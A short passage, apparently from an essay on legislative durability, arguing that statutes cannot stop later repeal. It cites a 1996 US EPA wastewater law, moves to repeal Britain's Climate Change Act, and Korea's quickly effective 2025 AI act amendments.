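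No drafting can stop a later legislature from changing the law. After an American court required stricter treatment of some industrial wastewater, Congress passed a law in March 1996 that restored EPA's earlier, more lenient approach (EPA, 1996). Britain's Climate Change Act could be repealed entirely. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal it if her party won a majority (Ward, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, 2025). A Conservative MP put a repeal motion on the Commons agenda for 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the country's political consensus on climate had broken down.

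Supporters of strong statutes can reply that repeal at least requires a public vote, whereas a minister can leave a threshold unchanged without anyone noticing. Requiring a vote protects better against neglect than against a determined majority, which can sometimes act quickly. Korea's Assembly, for example, has a single chamber, and its December 2025 amendments to the AI act began to take effect within weeks.
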